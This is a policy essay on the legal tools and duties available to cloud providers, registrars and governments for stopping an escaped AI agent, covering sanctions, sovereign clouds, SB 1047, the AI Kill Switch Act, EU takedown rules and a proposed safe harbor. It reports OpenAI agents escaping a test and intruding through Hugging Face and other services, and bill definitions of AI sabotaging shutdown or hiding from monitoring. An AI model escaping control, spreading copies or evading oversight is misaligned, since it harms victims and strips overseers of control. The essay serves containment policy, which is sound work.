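On October 9, 2026, the United States placed sanctions on the whole International Criminal Court (ICC). From April 7, 2027, they will bar US companies from dealing with it. A license exempts some internet services, including email, web hosting and video conferencing. Peter Harrell, a visiting scholar at Georgetown University, thinks Washington was trying not to strengthen Europe's case for doing without US technology, according to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* (2026). Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold about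 70 percent of Europe's cloud market.

The effects of US sanctions have spread beyond companies that US law directly binds. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the International Criminal Court (ICC), lost credit cards issued in Canada and the Netherlands after the United States sanctioned her in 2025. ProcoliX, a Dutch cloud and email company, has reportedly refused new contracts with the court. The source is *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026), an article in the Russian trade publication CNews that cites an unnamed diplomat through the state news agency TASS. The claim deserves some caution, partly because the ICC has issued an arrest warrant for Russia's president.

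The EU could add these sanctions to the blocking statute's annex, which would forbid European companies to comply with them. In *The Clock Is Ticking*, Reboul (2026) urges the Commission to do so before the US license expires. On October 20, Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, warned that the EU would have only "one chance" to use the statute and had to do it correctly (UNN, *Kallas paused the confrontation with Trump over U.S. sanctions*, 2026). On November 9 she called it a last resort, and the Commission had no date for a decision (EconoTimes, *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating*, 2026). A month after the US imposed sanctions it had threatened well in advance, European companies still did not know whether EU law would forbid them to comply.

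### A customer demands that service continue

On July 18, 2025, the EU sanctioned the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 percent of it. Microsoft then cut off Nayara's services, and employees lost their email, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). Nayara also said it could not reach its own data. It went to court that month to make Microsoft resume service.

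EU sanctions apply to companies formed in the EU and to business done there, so they do not bind an Indian company in India. Nayara argued that neither US nor Indian law required Microsoft to suspend its services, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). But EU sanctions do bind Microsoft's large Irish subsidiaries, so Microsoft had some reason to be careful.

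Nayara asked the Delhi High Court to order Microsoft to keep providing the services under their contract (*Nayara Energy Limited versus Microsoft Corporation (India) Pvt. Ltd*, 2025). On July 28 the judge declined to order anything before hearing from Microsoft and set a hearing for July 30. Microsoft restored the services before the hearing. The court then closed the case, left all the arguments open and allowed Nayara to file again. Nayara announced that the court had decided in its favor, according to WorldECR (2025), but the order contains no such ruling. A week later the judge added that Nayara could send Microsoft its grievances and that Microsoft would address them.

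The case therefore does not establish that an Indian court can force a US company to serve a customer under EU sanctions. Microsoft restored Nayara's service two days after Nayara sued, which suggests the lawsuit helped, though Microsoft may also have worried about its other Indian customers. A provider that suspends a suspected AI agent should expect similar pressure to restore service within days.

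### Local subsidiaries and sovereign clouds

Cloud companies have tried to reduce these conflicts by limiting what foreign governments can reach. They set up local companies, keep customers' data in one region and let local staff control access. They often call the result a sovereign cloud, a service designed to stay under the control of the customer's own country or region.

According to Microsoft, an Irish company owns all of its European data-center businesses, and a board made up only of European nationals has overseen them since June 26, 2025. Microsoft also keeps European customers' data in Europe by default for its main cloud services. These arrangements make a foreign order harder to carry out, but the US parent still owns the Irish company. If the parent can retrieve data from Frankfurt or switch off a machine there, a US court can order it to do so. Splitting services by region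 protects better against accidents than against orders from a court with power over the owner.

Some sovereign clouds are owned by companies other than their technology supplier. Capgemini and Orange, two French companies, run Bleu, and a subsidiary of the German software company SAP runs Delos Cloud. Both use Microsoft's technology. Microsoft could not switch them off on a US order, although it could be told to stop supplying updates.

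In April 2025, Microsoft also promised to contest "promptly and vigorously" any government's order to suspend or cease its cloud operations in Europe, in court if necessary. It has since written this promise into contracts with European national governments and the Commission, according to *One year on* (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026). If Microsoft lost in court, European partners could take over, using copies of its code stored in Switzerland.

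### Would these promises slow an emergency shutdown?

Microsoft's promise applies when a government orders a suspension. It does not restrict Microsoft's contractual right to stop a workload that is attacking someone. The promise also seems aimed at an order to shut down services across Europe or for a whole government, and may not cover an order about 200 GPUs. Most private customers, including a reseller, would not have the promise in their contracts.

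Microsoft's contractual duty to contest suspension orders could still cause delay if an escaped agent hijacked a European ministry's cloud account and a US agency ordered Microsoft to suspend it. Its lawyers might hesitate to let engineers suspend the account voluntarily while the company was fighting the order in court. Microsoft could comply with the order while contesting it, but the contract could say this more clearly. A sentence allowing the provider to isolate a workload on its own evidence, whatever any government has ordered, would remove most of the problem.

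Access controls may delay a response more than the courtroom promise does. European residents must approve and monitor all remote access by Microsoft's engineers to systems that store and process European customers' data. If the engineer who understands an AI agent is in the United States and it is three in the morning in Frankfurt, someone in Europe has to be awake to approve the work. Stopping a machine may not require access to the data on it, but copying its memory for investigators probably would.

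Backup partners that can restart a suspended service are useful if a government cuts off a hospital for political reasons. But if the suspension was meant to stop an AI agent, restoring everything from the last copy could restart the agent too. Microsoft's European partners would need to know which workloads to leave off, and the people who know might work for the company that had to suspend the service.

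The US agency would take longest to reach a separately owned cloud such as Delos. But the cloud's own staff could act within minutes on a warning they trusted, so the delay depends mainly on whether the agency has a contact there.

### A US order and a German objection

In the invented case, a US agency validly orders the American parent company to suspend the whole reseller account because nobody yet knows which machines the agent is using. A German authority objects because the account also runs software for hospitals.

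The company should first find out whether the German authority has issued a binding order or only expressed concern. US courts generally give more weight to a foreign legal prohibition than to a foreign government's preference, so the company should ask for the objection in writing, with its legal basis. The blocking statute would not help because the US order is not in its annex.

The two governments may disagree about less than it seems, because the agent's 200 GPUs do not run the hospital software. If the reseller can identify those GPUs, the company can block their outside connections at once and tell both governments. The German government would have no hospital software to protect on those machines, and the US agency might agree to exempt the rest of the account, much as the ICC license exempts email.

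If the reseller doesn't answer, the company has a real conflict. Obeying the US order could endanger patients and break German law, while ignoring it could bring penalties against the parent. Blocking all of the account's internet connections except those to the hospitals' addresses might contain the agent while keeping the software online. The agent could still try to get out through a hospital's network, so this would work for hours at most. An engineer in the United States could also shut everything down before the German objection arrived, so a provider should decide in advance which staff can act on a foreign order and whether they must call the local office first. Local managers may face claims for wrongful suspension, as well as orders that their American colleagues never see.

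Both governments would also want the logs:

| Material | Request from US authorities | Request from German authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Billing records and GPU use | The CLOUD Act reaches them; Article 32 favors a treaty request if disclosure would break EU or German law | German law can require them; US law does not bar giving such records to a foreign government |
| Connection logs that identify hospital staff or patients | The same, plus the GDPR's limits on transfers | German law can require them, subject to data protection rules |
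| The agent's files and memory | A US warrant can require them | US law generally bars the company from disclosing communications to a foreign government, except with consent or through a treaty or executive agreement |

German investigators can also use EU rules on electronic evidence, which have applied since August 18, 2026. The rules let a prosecutor order a provider in another member state to produce data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency that threatens lives. A US company that serves Germany through a Luxembourg subsidiary could receive such an order while American law forbade it to hand over the agent's messages. An agreement under the CLOUD Act could remove the barriers on both sides.

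Until there is one, the reseller's consent may be the fastest solution for the agent's files. The cloud company should preserve everything in Frankfurt and copy nothing to the United States before its lawyers have answered. It can wait days to hand over most of the material, but investigators need the addresses the agent has contacted sooner, to find other copies of the agent.

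## Proposals for emergency duties and legal protection

Existing law mostly leaves a provider free to stop an escaped AI agent or ignore it. Early proposals to change this focused on cloud companies' largest customers, and later ones have focused on AI developers. Few cover a company that finds someone else's agent on its machines. The best precedents for such a rule are laws on terrorist content, football piracy and money laundering.

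### Duties for companies that rent out computing power

Heim and colleagues want governments to use cloud companies to help enforce rules on AI developers. Governments already use airlines this way, by making them verify passengers' identities and refuse boarding in certain cases. Under the proposal, a cloud company could refuse to start a large training run until the developer proved that it had notified the government. Random checks on customers would be enough for less risky work, while riskier work might need continuous monitoring. All providers would report in the same format so that a developer could not avoid the rules by splitting its work among several companies.

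The paper also separates checking from enforcement, so a provider could cut off a customer based on information from the police even if its own checks had found nothing. That would suit an AI emergency, in which the evidence is likely to come from outside the provider.

California's legislature passed a more direct shutdown duty in August 2024. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, mainly regulated developers, but one section covered anyone operating a computing cluster with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations a second. That is about 320,000 A100 chips. The section applied when a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, generally one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The operator would have had to:

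- collect the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose;
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model;
- check the information again before each repeated use on that scale;
- record the addresses and times of access, and keep its compliance records for seven years;
- be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of the resources running the customer's models.

California's SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down a customer's computing resources, but it did not specify when they had to do so. It also gave them no immunity for mistaken shutdowns. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, arguing that rules based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security about smaller models. He did not single out the cluster section. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires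 large developers to publish safety information and report incidents but puts no duties on cluster operators.

Newsom's objection would apply to the invented case. The agent's 200 GPUs would need decades to train a covered model, so the cloud company would not have needed a shutdown switch for that customer. A switch built for its largest customers would probably work for small ones too, though.

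### The cloud identity rule that Commerce never finished

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for cloud services in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). US cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to report foreign customers who might be training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce could have ordered them to restrict accounts linked to particular foreign attackers, or to countries where many people misused US cloud services, but it would have had to investigate first, which would have made the power too slow for an emergency.

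If the hypothetical reseller had been German, the rule would have required it to check who was renting the 200 GPUs. This might have exposed a false name, although some commenters on an earlier version of the rule thought attackers were skilled enough to get past identity checks.

Privacy groups worried about what the government would learn from the reports. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, points out in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* that a company can't tell which customers are foreign without also asking Americans for proof. The reports on AI training would also have included phone numbers and payment details that the Stored Communications Act protects. This is a serious objection to routine reports about customers who have done nothing wrong, but a weaker one to a report about a single account that is attacking a university,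 since the provider can describe the attack without naming the customer.

Industry groups objected too. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from a technology policy institute, argues that the government had not shown why the rule was needed or how it would work, and that it could make foreign customers distrust US clouds. The rule would also have imposed costs on smaller providers. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) notes that most of the group's members, which include hosting companies and registrars, are small or medium-sized.

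The proposal included an exemption that a future emergency law could copy. A company with a good program for deterring abuse could ask Commerce to excuse it from the identity checks, and could then spend the money on finding attackers instead of collecting documents.

AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as proposed but not finalized. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 order behind the rule's AI training reports. The identity checks rest on a 2021 order that he signed, so Commerce could probably still finalize that part.

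Commerce has since used export controls to get some of the same information. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if the exporter knows the data center will supply a large amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The threshold is roughly the computing power of 760 NVIDIA H100 chips. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), data-center operators may now need to ask about their customers' customers, which their existing contracts may not allow.

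That could eventually help a cloud company find out who is behind a reseller's account. But the rule covers who gets computing power, not what they do with it, so it would not apply to the agent's 200 GPUs. Its legal basis is also uncertain. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), Commerce had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and a bill to give Commerce clear authority has not become law.

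### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the Commerce Department recently had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models. The sponsors want to give the government a power designed for shutting down AI models.

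The House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers a company only if it operates an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, or a product that contains one; offers the system to others, for example through an API; and earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. A cloud company that sells access to such a system could meet all three conditions, but renting machines to someone who runs one would not be enough.

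The Department of Homeland Security would require these companies to be able to stop a model from producing answers, cut off its users and shut it down. They would have 15 days to report an incident. The department could also give emergency orders:

1. The secretary of homeland security consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and determines that an incident has occurred. Incidents include an AI system sabotaging a shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage also counts.
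2. The secretary orders the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown.
3. The company preserves the model's weights and operating records, warns users where practicable, and confirms that it has obeyed. The department then checks.
4. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but must obey in the meantime. The secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

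After a hearing, the department could fine a company up to $20 million for each day that it defied an order. If a company petitioned at the last minute and kept defying the order until the secretary's five days were over, it could owe up to $140 million. Other violations could bring fines of up to $2 million a day.

The bill as introduced contains no safe harbor. A company's good-faith efforts to comply count only when the department sets the size of a fine. If customers sued a developer over service lost because it obeyed an order, the developer could argue that the law had required the shutdown. A developer that shut down its model before receiving an order would not have that defense, so the bill gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise waiting for an order.

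In the hypothetical case, the agent clearly meets the bill's definition of a loss of control. The secretary could send an order to the developer if the developer earned enough to be covered, but the developer's switch would not work on a copy running on rented GPUs. The bill does not authorize the secretary to send the order to the cloud company, the reseller, the CDN or the registrar.

The bill is also a poor fit for the Hugging Face intrusion. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and that OpenAI's agents escaped from a test while using an unreleased model. The copy on Lieu's website has a print date of July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which may explain the mismatch.

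On November 26 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted it passed before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, or he would have to reintroduce it. Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, expects some opposition because the switches would be costly to build, according to TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*. She also says some companies already ask AI vendors for similar powers in their contracts.

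### Other bills and response plans

The FRONTIER Act, introduced on the same day, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Its main duties fall on companies that train the most advanced models (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The Stop Rogue AI Act, which its sponsors announced in September, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines for tracking AI agents and verifying who built them. These might help a cloud company recognize agents that follow the guidelines, but an escaped agent probably would not follow them.

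Research groups have also written plans for a loss of control over AI. Gruetzemacher summarizes two by the research organization RAND, which focus on how well institutions prepare and work together, and a more specific playbook by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. His summaries include no particular duty for cloud or hosting companies. Apollo's playbook recommends limiting where an AI system runs, which tools it has and what it may do with them. Whoever deploys the system would make those choices before anything goes wrong. Another RAND paper covers measures for a much larger disaster, such as shutting down the internet worldwide. None of this would help data center staff decide whether to disconnect a particular group of GPUs.

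### The EU's one-hour rule

Some infrastructure companies already have to obey urgent orders. Since June 2022, an authority in any EU country has been able to order a hosting company to remove terrorist content within one hour of receiving the order. A company that persistently fails to comply can be fined up to 4 percent of its worldwide revenue.

Several features of the regulation make the deadline workable. Each company must set up a contact point for receiving orders. The authority must explain the procedure to a company at least 12 hours before sending it a first order, except in an emergency. If an order contains an obvious mistake or too little information, the company asks for a correction, and the one-hour deadline starts when the correction arrives. When an order comes from another country, the company or the person who posted the content has 48 hours to ask the authority in the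 company's home country to review it. That authority has 72 hours to decide, and can cancel the order if it finds that the order seriously breaches the rules or fundamental rights.

The order also has to identify the content, usually by its web address, so the company doesn't need to search for it. An equivalent order for an AI emergency would need to give the machine's address and the exact time of the activity. If the authority knew only that an agent was somewhere in Frankfurt, an hour would not be enough for the company to find it.

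The regulation covers companies that store content and make it available to the public. Its preamble excludes registrars, registries and companies that only provide DDoS protection, so a similar AI law would have to name them to reach the agent's .com domain name.

### Italy's 30-minute rule

Italy's Piracy Shield, which started in February 2024, is faster and has caused more trouble. Football leagues and other rights holders enter the addresses of illegal streams into an online platform run by AGCOM, the communications regulator. Internet providers have 30 minutes to block the addresses. Nobody independently reviews each address before it is blocked, because the law targets live matches, which lose most of their value once they are over.

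In February 2024, the system blocked a shared Cloudflare address, which made sites with no connection to football unreachable in Italy. That October it blocked a domain that Google Drive uses for downloads, and for several hours many Italians could not open their files. Researchers led by the University of Twente later found that the blocks had affected hundreds of legitimate websites.

AGCOM also wanted Cloudflare to block the listed names on its public DNS service, which people around the world use. Cloudflare refused, and in January 2026 AGCOM announced a fine of about €14 million, roughly 1 percent of the company's worldwide revenue. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, called the scheme censorship and threatened to remove the company's servers from Italian cities and withdraw free security services from the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina. Cloudflare said it would challenge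 the fine.

An order against the agent in the invented case could repeat the Cloudflare mistake, because the agent's coordinating server is behind a CDN. If an official copied the address from the cloud company's logs into an order, internet providers might block thousands of harmless websites along with the agent. Italy's system also gives rights holders little reason to check their lists carefully, because others bear most of the harm from a mistake.

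### How US law protects banks that report customers

US banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury Department, normally within 30 days, and must not tell the customer. In return, the law protects them from lawsuits over the report, whether the claim is under federal law, state law or a contract. This protection is much wider than what cloud companies have for suspending a customer.

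Courts disagree about whether a bank must act in good faith to get this protection. In 1997, the federal appeals court in Atlanta required a good-faith suspicion that a law might have been broken. Two years later, the federal appeals court in New York found no such requirement in the statute's text. Under the New York court's reading, a bank could be immune even if an employee filed a false report out of spite.

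Banks have a strong incentive to over-report, because they can be punished for missing a crime but not for filing an unnecessary report. In the 2023 fiscal year, US financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports. An unnecessary report usually does the customer little harm because it goes into a confidential database, but an unnecessary suspension can take a hospital's software offline. Giving infrastructure providers the same immunity for suspensions would therefore be a mistake.

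A newer banking rule would be easier to adapt. Since 2021, law enforcement agencies have been able to ask a bank in writing to keep a suspicious account open while the agency watches it, and a bank that does so is protected from penalties under the anti-money-laundering law. Under a similar rule, a US agency that wanted the cloud company to leave the agent running would have to ask in writing and give an end date. The rule should not apply while the agent is attacking somebody, because the victims would be harmed for the sake of the investigation.

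### A safe harbor for emergency suspension: trigger and evidence

A safe harbor for cloud companies could combine parts of these laws. The version below is one possible design, with illustrative time limits. Congress could add it to the 2015 cybersecurity law, which permits defensive measures but doesn't shield companies from lawsuits over them. The EU would need a matching rule.

The protection should start when a provider reasonably believes that a system on its service has created an AI emergency. The AI Kill Switch Act's definition would be harder for a provider to use because it depends on the developer's intended goal. A provider can observe an intrusion coming from its machines or receive a report from the developer that a copy has escaped. The protection should apply whether or not the system escaped from a test.

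The provider should write down its evidence before it acts, or within an hour of acting if it cannot wait. An anonymous email should not be enough evidence, and a developer's report should count only if the provider confirms it through a contact arranged in advance. The provider's belief that there is an emergency should have to be reasonable as well as honest. Otherwise the law would protect a company that sincerely believed a message it never tried to check.

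A provider should not have to scan customers' files to qualify for the safe harbor. That requirement would amount to a surveillance duty, and CDT's objections to the identity rule would apply to it even more strongly.

Officials could also abuse the safe harbor by pressing a provider to take down a critic's website and pointing out that the provider is protected from lawsuits. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce companies into punishing speech the officials dislike, but customers can rarely prove what an official said in a phone call. The provider should therefore have to record every government contact about the incident, and an official's request should not count as evidence. An agency that won't share its evidence should have to issue a formal order, which the customer can challenge in court.

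### Scope and time limit

The protection should cover the smallest cut-off that would work. In the invented case, that means blocking and then stopping the 200 GPUs. Protection should extend to the whole reseller account only if the company has tried and failed to identify the agent's machines, and only for a short time, such as six hours. The company should keep the hospitals' connections open if it can do so safely.

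A provider might avoid building better tools because its ignorance would justify cutting off everyone. To prevent this, the law could borrow from SB 1047 and protect only companies that have staff on call at all hours, a tested way to isolate one customer, and resellers who track which machines belong to whom. Smaller hosting companies could share an on-call service.

The protection for the narrow cut-off could last 72 hours, long enough to cover a weekend, and an independent reviewer could extend it. If the provider did not ask for an extension, it could keep the agent switched off but would then have to rely on its contract.

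### Notice and preserved evidence

The provider should tell its direct customer about the suspension at once. In the hypothetical case, an engineer could phone the reseller without warning the agent, as long as the reseller did not automatically forward the message. If the direct customer is the agent, or someone helping it, the law could let the provider wait up to 72 hours. That exception would not override the Digital Services Act's deadline for giving reasons. The provider should also report the suspension to a public agency within a day, and the agency should publish the number of reports and how many were mistaken.

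The provider should preserve the agent's disks and memory before stopping the machines, unless waiting would let the harm continue. These copies raise the surveillance problem again, particularly if they include other customers' data. US law already lets officials require a provider to preserve records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while they seek legal authority to obtain them. The safe harbor could use the same period. The provider would lock the copies away and hand them over only with legal authority or the customer's consent. If nobody had made a valid request by the end of the period, the provider would delete them.

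### Review and compensation

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary who gives an order also reviews it. A safe harbor should assign review to someone else, perhaps a small group of judges with technical advisers, on call at nights and weekends. The EU's 72-hour review shows that legislators can require a decision much faster than the ten days a US judge took to rule on Parler's request. The provider would have to justify the suspension. If it failed, it would have to restore service immediately, but it would keep its protection for the time before the ruling if its original belief had been reasonable.

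The customer would still have lost money. In the earlier invented example, a mistaken suspension cost $8 million, while waiting caused $50 million of damage if the report was true, of which the company expected to pay 10 percent. Suspending lowered total expected losses if the report was at least 14 percent likely to be true. With complete immunity, the company would save money by suspending on any report, even one with a 1 percent chance of being true, and about 99 of every 100 suspensions on reports that weak would be mistakes.

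The company's incentive would match everyone's interest if it paid the same share of both losses. It would then suspend when:

(1 − probability that the report is true) × 10% × $8 million < probability that the report is true × 10% × $50 million

The two 10 percent figures cancel out, leaving the 14 percent threshold. The company would therefore pay $800,000 after a mistaken suspension, and a fund would pay the other $7.2 million. AI developers could finance the fund, much as US nuclear plant operators share the cost of a very large accident. The fund could also recover money from anyone who knowingly sent a false report.

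In practice nobody would know the company's share so precisely, and a court might take years to settle it. A fixed percentage in the law would be less exact but would let the company work out its costs in advance. The hospitals would probably care more about the six-hour limit than about the fund.

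## Whether private firms should act as emergency regulators

A safe harbor would reduce a cloud company's legal risk in stopping an escaped AI agent, but it would also strengthen a power that voters never gave the company. Many of those a suspension could hurt, such as the hospitals in the invented case, have no contract with the company.

### The argument for acting first

The case for private emergency power rests on four claims:

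1. An AI agent can do harm faster than a government can act.
2. The provider controls the machines or connections that the agent uses.
3. The provider can reverse a suspension.
4. A later review can correct mistakes.

If all four are true, a provider should be free to act first and justify itself afterward.

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 fits poorly with the claim that providers act quickly. OpenAI's agents worked through other companies' services for days, and none of those companies has said that it stopped them. Courts can also be fast when a plaintiff has already investigated, as Microsoft's same-day order against the Waledac botnet showed. But once somebody knows which machines an agent is on, a cloud engineer can stop them in minutes, while an official with the same information still has to find a legal power and someone at the company to carry out the order. Speed is therefore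 a good reason to let providers act on strong evidence, but not to rely on them to find agents. Even that reason might disappear if a government office could check a report and issue an order within ten minutes at any hour, since providers would then need to act alone only when the office didn't answer.

Controlling a service does not by itself give a company the right to cut it off. An article on the technology blog Techdirt (2021) compares infrastructure companies to plumbers and raises the question of whether a plumber should be able to shut off the water "indefinitely with no oversight". Most people would let a plumber close a valve if a burst pipe was flooding the apartment below, but would object if he kept it closed for a month or closed it because he disliked the tenant. The cloud company in the invented case has a stronger case for acting than the plumber because its own machines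 are causing the harm. A registrar has a weaker case because it can only make the agent harder to reach.

Reversing a suspension does not undo its effects. Railway needed hours to recover after Google restored its account, and a hospital can't undo a night of delayed treatment. Leaving an agent running can also do permanent damage, because nobody can recall stolen data or a copy of the agent that has reached another company's servers. A provider should therefore compare the permanent harm on each side. This will often justify stopping the agent's 200 GPUs, but much less often suspending the reseller's whole account.

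A later review helps only if it happens, and the customer usually has to press for it. Balkin (2018), in *Free Speech in the Algorithmic Society*, describes a similar problem with censorship. Normally people can speak without permission, and officials have to decide whether a prosecution is worth the trouble. If people need permission first, they stay silent until an official acts on their request. Similarly, a suspended customer's service stays off until someone at the provider reads the appeal. Lawmakers could shift the burden to the provider by making a suspension expire unless the provider justifies it to an outsider.

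These claims support letting providers stop particular machines for a short time, on evidence that others can check. They don't support giving providers a regulator's wider powers to set rules for AI developers, inspect customers or decide who may run a model, because none of that has to happen within minutes.

### Companies as governors and neutral states

Several scholars, including Yale law professor Jack Balkin, have studied technology companies that behave like governments. Balkin counts cloud services, hosting companies and the domain name system as part of the infrastructure of speech. Governments pressure the owners of this infrastructure, who are easy to find and have assets to lose, because speakers may be anonymous, abroad, unable to pay a fine or even "an army of bots". The same reasoning applies to an escaped AI agent, which no court can fine or imprison.

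Balkin calls the largest infrastructure owners "special-purpose sovereigns". He worries that they will block too much when a government threatens them, since the speech they remove belongs to somebody else. In *Free Speech Is a Triangle* (Balkin, 2018), he argues that basic internet services should generally not discriminate by content or viewpoint. He thinks this rule should cover companies like Cloudflare because unpopular speakers need protection from attacks, cutting off a site also removes its harmless content, and the companies decide in private without a fair procedure. When private companies block speech for a government, he writes, they act as "prosecutor, judge, jury, and executioner".

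Balkin also thought in 2018 that the fear of AI breaking free of human control distracted people from the companies behind the technology. The events of July 2026 make that fear harder to dismiss. But his point still applies to the response, because a company that decides to switch off an agent's machines has its own interests.

*The New Governors* (Klonick, 2018) describes the moderation of speech by Facebook, YouTube and Twitter as a system of governance. According to Balkin's summary of Klonick's work, Facebook and YouTube began with loose standards and moved to detailed rules as they grew, took on users in more countries and hired more moderators. In one of her examples, a Norwegian newspaper complained and Facebook restored a famous photograph of a naked Vietnamese girl fleeing a napalm attack, although it had probably removed the same picture thousands of times when less powerful people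 posted it.

Cloud companies may treat customers just as unequally. Google, for example, began restoring SSLMate's service soon after a public complaint by SSLMate's founder drew attention. Moderators who make thousands of decisions a day can notice inconsistencies and write better rules. A cloud company might face an escaped AI agent once in several years, so it would have to write and practice its rules without that experience.

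In *Digital Switzerlands*, law professor Kristen Eichensehr examines technology companies' suggestion that they resemble neutral states. She separates two claims within it: that the companies are on a par with the governments that regulate them, and that they are in some sense neutral. Microsoft's promise to contest orders to suspend its European cloud is an example of the first claim. She asks whether companies that lack democratic features can hold such power legitimately, and whether companies that want to be treated like governments should have to respect the same values.

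If providers are like neutral states, they have less freedom than it might seem. Under the traditional law of neutrality, a neutral state must not let a country at war move troops across its territory. A provider claiming to be neutral would have a similar reason not to let an agent attack a university from its machines, whoever built the agent.

*Surveillance Intermediaries* (Rozenshtein) argues that companies such as Apple, Google and Facebook limit government surveillance because the government depends on their cooperation. They challenge orders in court, campaign for policy changes and design products that make surveillance harder. In 2016, Apple fought an order to help the FBI unlock a terrorist's iPhone. But companies do not usually resist. In one six-month period, Google received 16,823 requests from law enforcement and supplied at least some data for about 80 percent of them, according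 to the Harvard Law Review's *Developments in the Law* (2018).

Emergency powers could weaken the protection customers get when a provider refuses government requests for their data. If a provider's security staff spent years working with an agency on AI emergencies, they might become less willing to refuse its other requests. The provider could have different staff answer ordinary demands for data.

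### The case against intervention

The Electronic Frontier Foundation and more than 50 other groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, oppose most interventions by infrastructure companies far removed from the content. Their statement, Protect the Stack's *Why Infrastructure Providers Should Not Police Content*, argues that these companies have blunt tools and often cannot notify the people they affect, and that their interventions do the most harm to people with little power. It adds that governments will try to take over any procedure for removing content, and that customers may have no other provider. It allows "rare exceptions" without listing them.

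EFF has since narrowed its position. It conceded that in one 2022 dispute Cloudflare was "not really infra", because the site could do without the service, though it would load slightly slower and occasionally test visitors for bots. EFF worries most about a speaker losing access to the internet "with little or no recourse". After Ukraine asked RIPE, which allocates internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, to withdraw Russia's addresses, EFF asked whether there should be exceptions for emergencies.

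Tristan Goodman defends a limited role for infrastructure providers in *A Principled Approach to Infrastructure Moderation* (2024). He points out that some platforms now do little moderation, which leaves the companies that keep them online next in line to act. An escaped AI agent is a more extreme case, since nobody above the provider is running the service responsibly.

### When the target is a program

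The objections from Balkin and the EFF coalition are mainly about speech. Some of them weaken when a provider stops a running program, while others become stronger.

The objection about viewpoint weakens the most, because a cloud company can decide to stop GPUs that are attacking a university without considering anyone's views. The objection about blunt tools is also weaker for cloud companies. The coalition says that AWS can deny service only to an entire site or account, but a cloud company can often block or stop individual machines. A registrar still has to suspend a whole domain name.

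Collateral damage is just as serious when no one's speech is involved, because patients still suffer if they lose access to hospital software. Giving notice is harder, because a website's owner can usually learn about a complaint before losing service, but advance notice to an agent would give it time to copy itself.

Secrecy is also a bigger problem in an AI emergency. When Cloudflare dropped the Daily Stormer, anyone could read the site and judge the decision. If a provider shut down 200 encrypted GPUs, claiming they contained an escaped agent, outsiders couldn't inspect them to check. They would have to trust the provider or someone who had examined its evidence, so a false accusation would be easier to make and harder to disprove.

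EFF is more willing to accept a cut-off if the customer can easily change providers. But in an AI emergency, a cut-off may affect bystanders more than its target, because an agent that can easily change providers may escape the response, while a small hospital supplier with no backup suffers the full harm of a mistake.

### Conflicts of interest

A provider may have a financial reason to protect a developer whose agent has escaped. After OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 percent of it. By the end of 2024, Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic, which Google also partly owns. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and NVIDIA up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Each of these investors also competes with AI developers or sells to several of them.

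Suppose a cloud company owns 20 percent of a developer worth $500 billion, and news of an escaped agent would reduce the developer's value by 1 percent. The cloud company's share of the loss would be $1 billion. In the earlier hypothetical calculation, its average legal cost of leaving a real agent running was $5 million.

The cloud company could avoid much of that $1 billion loss by stopping the agent and telling nobody, but then other providers would not know to look for copies. The conflict of interest may therefore affect what the company discloses more than what it switches off. But a provider that has invested in the developer probably knows whom to call there, and could confirm a report faster than a provider with no stake. It would also lose more if the agent did serious damage.

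If the escaped agent belonged to a competitor, the cloud company might instead be tempted to suspend more of the competitor's machines than necessary, or to restore them slowly. It could also learn valuable secrets from the copies it made as evidence. Having an outsider hold the copies would reduce that risk.

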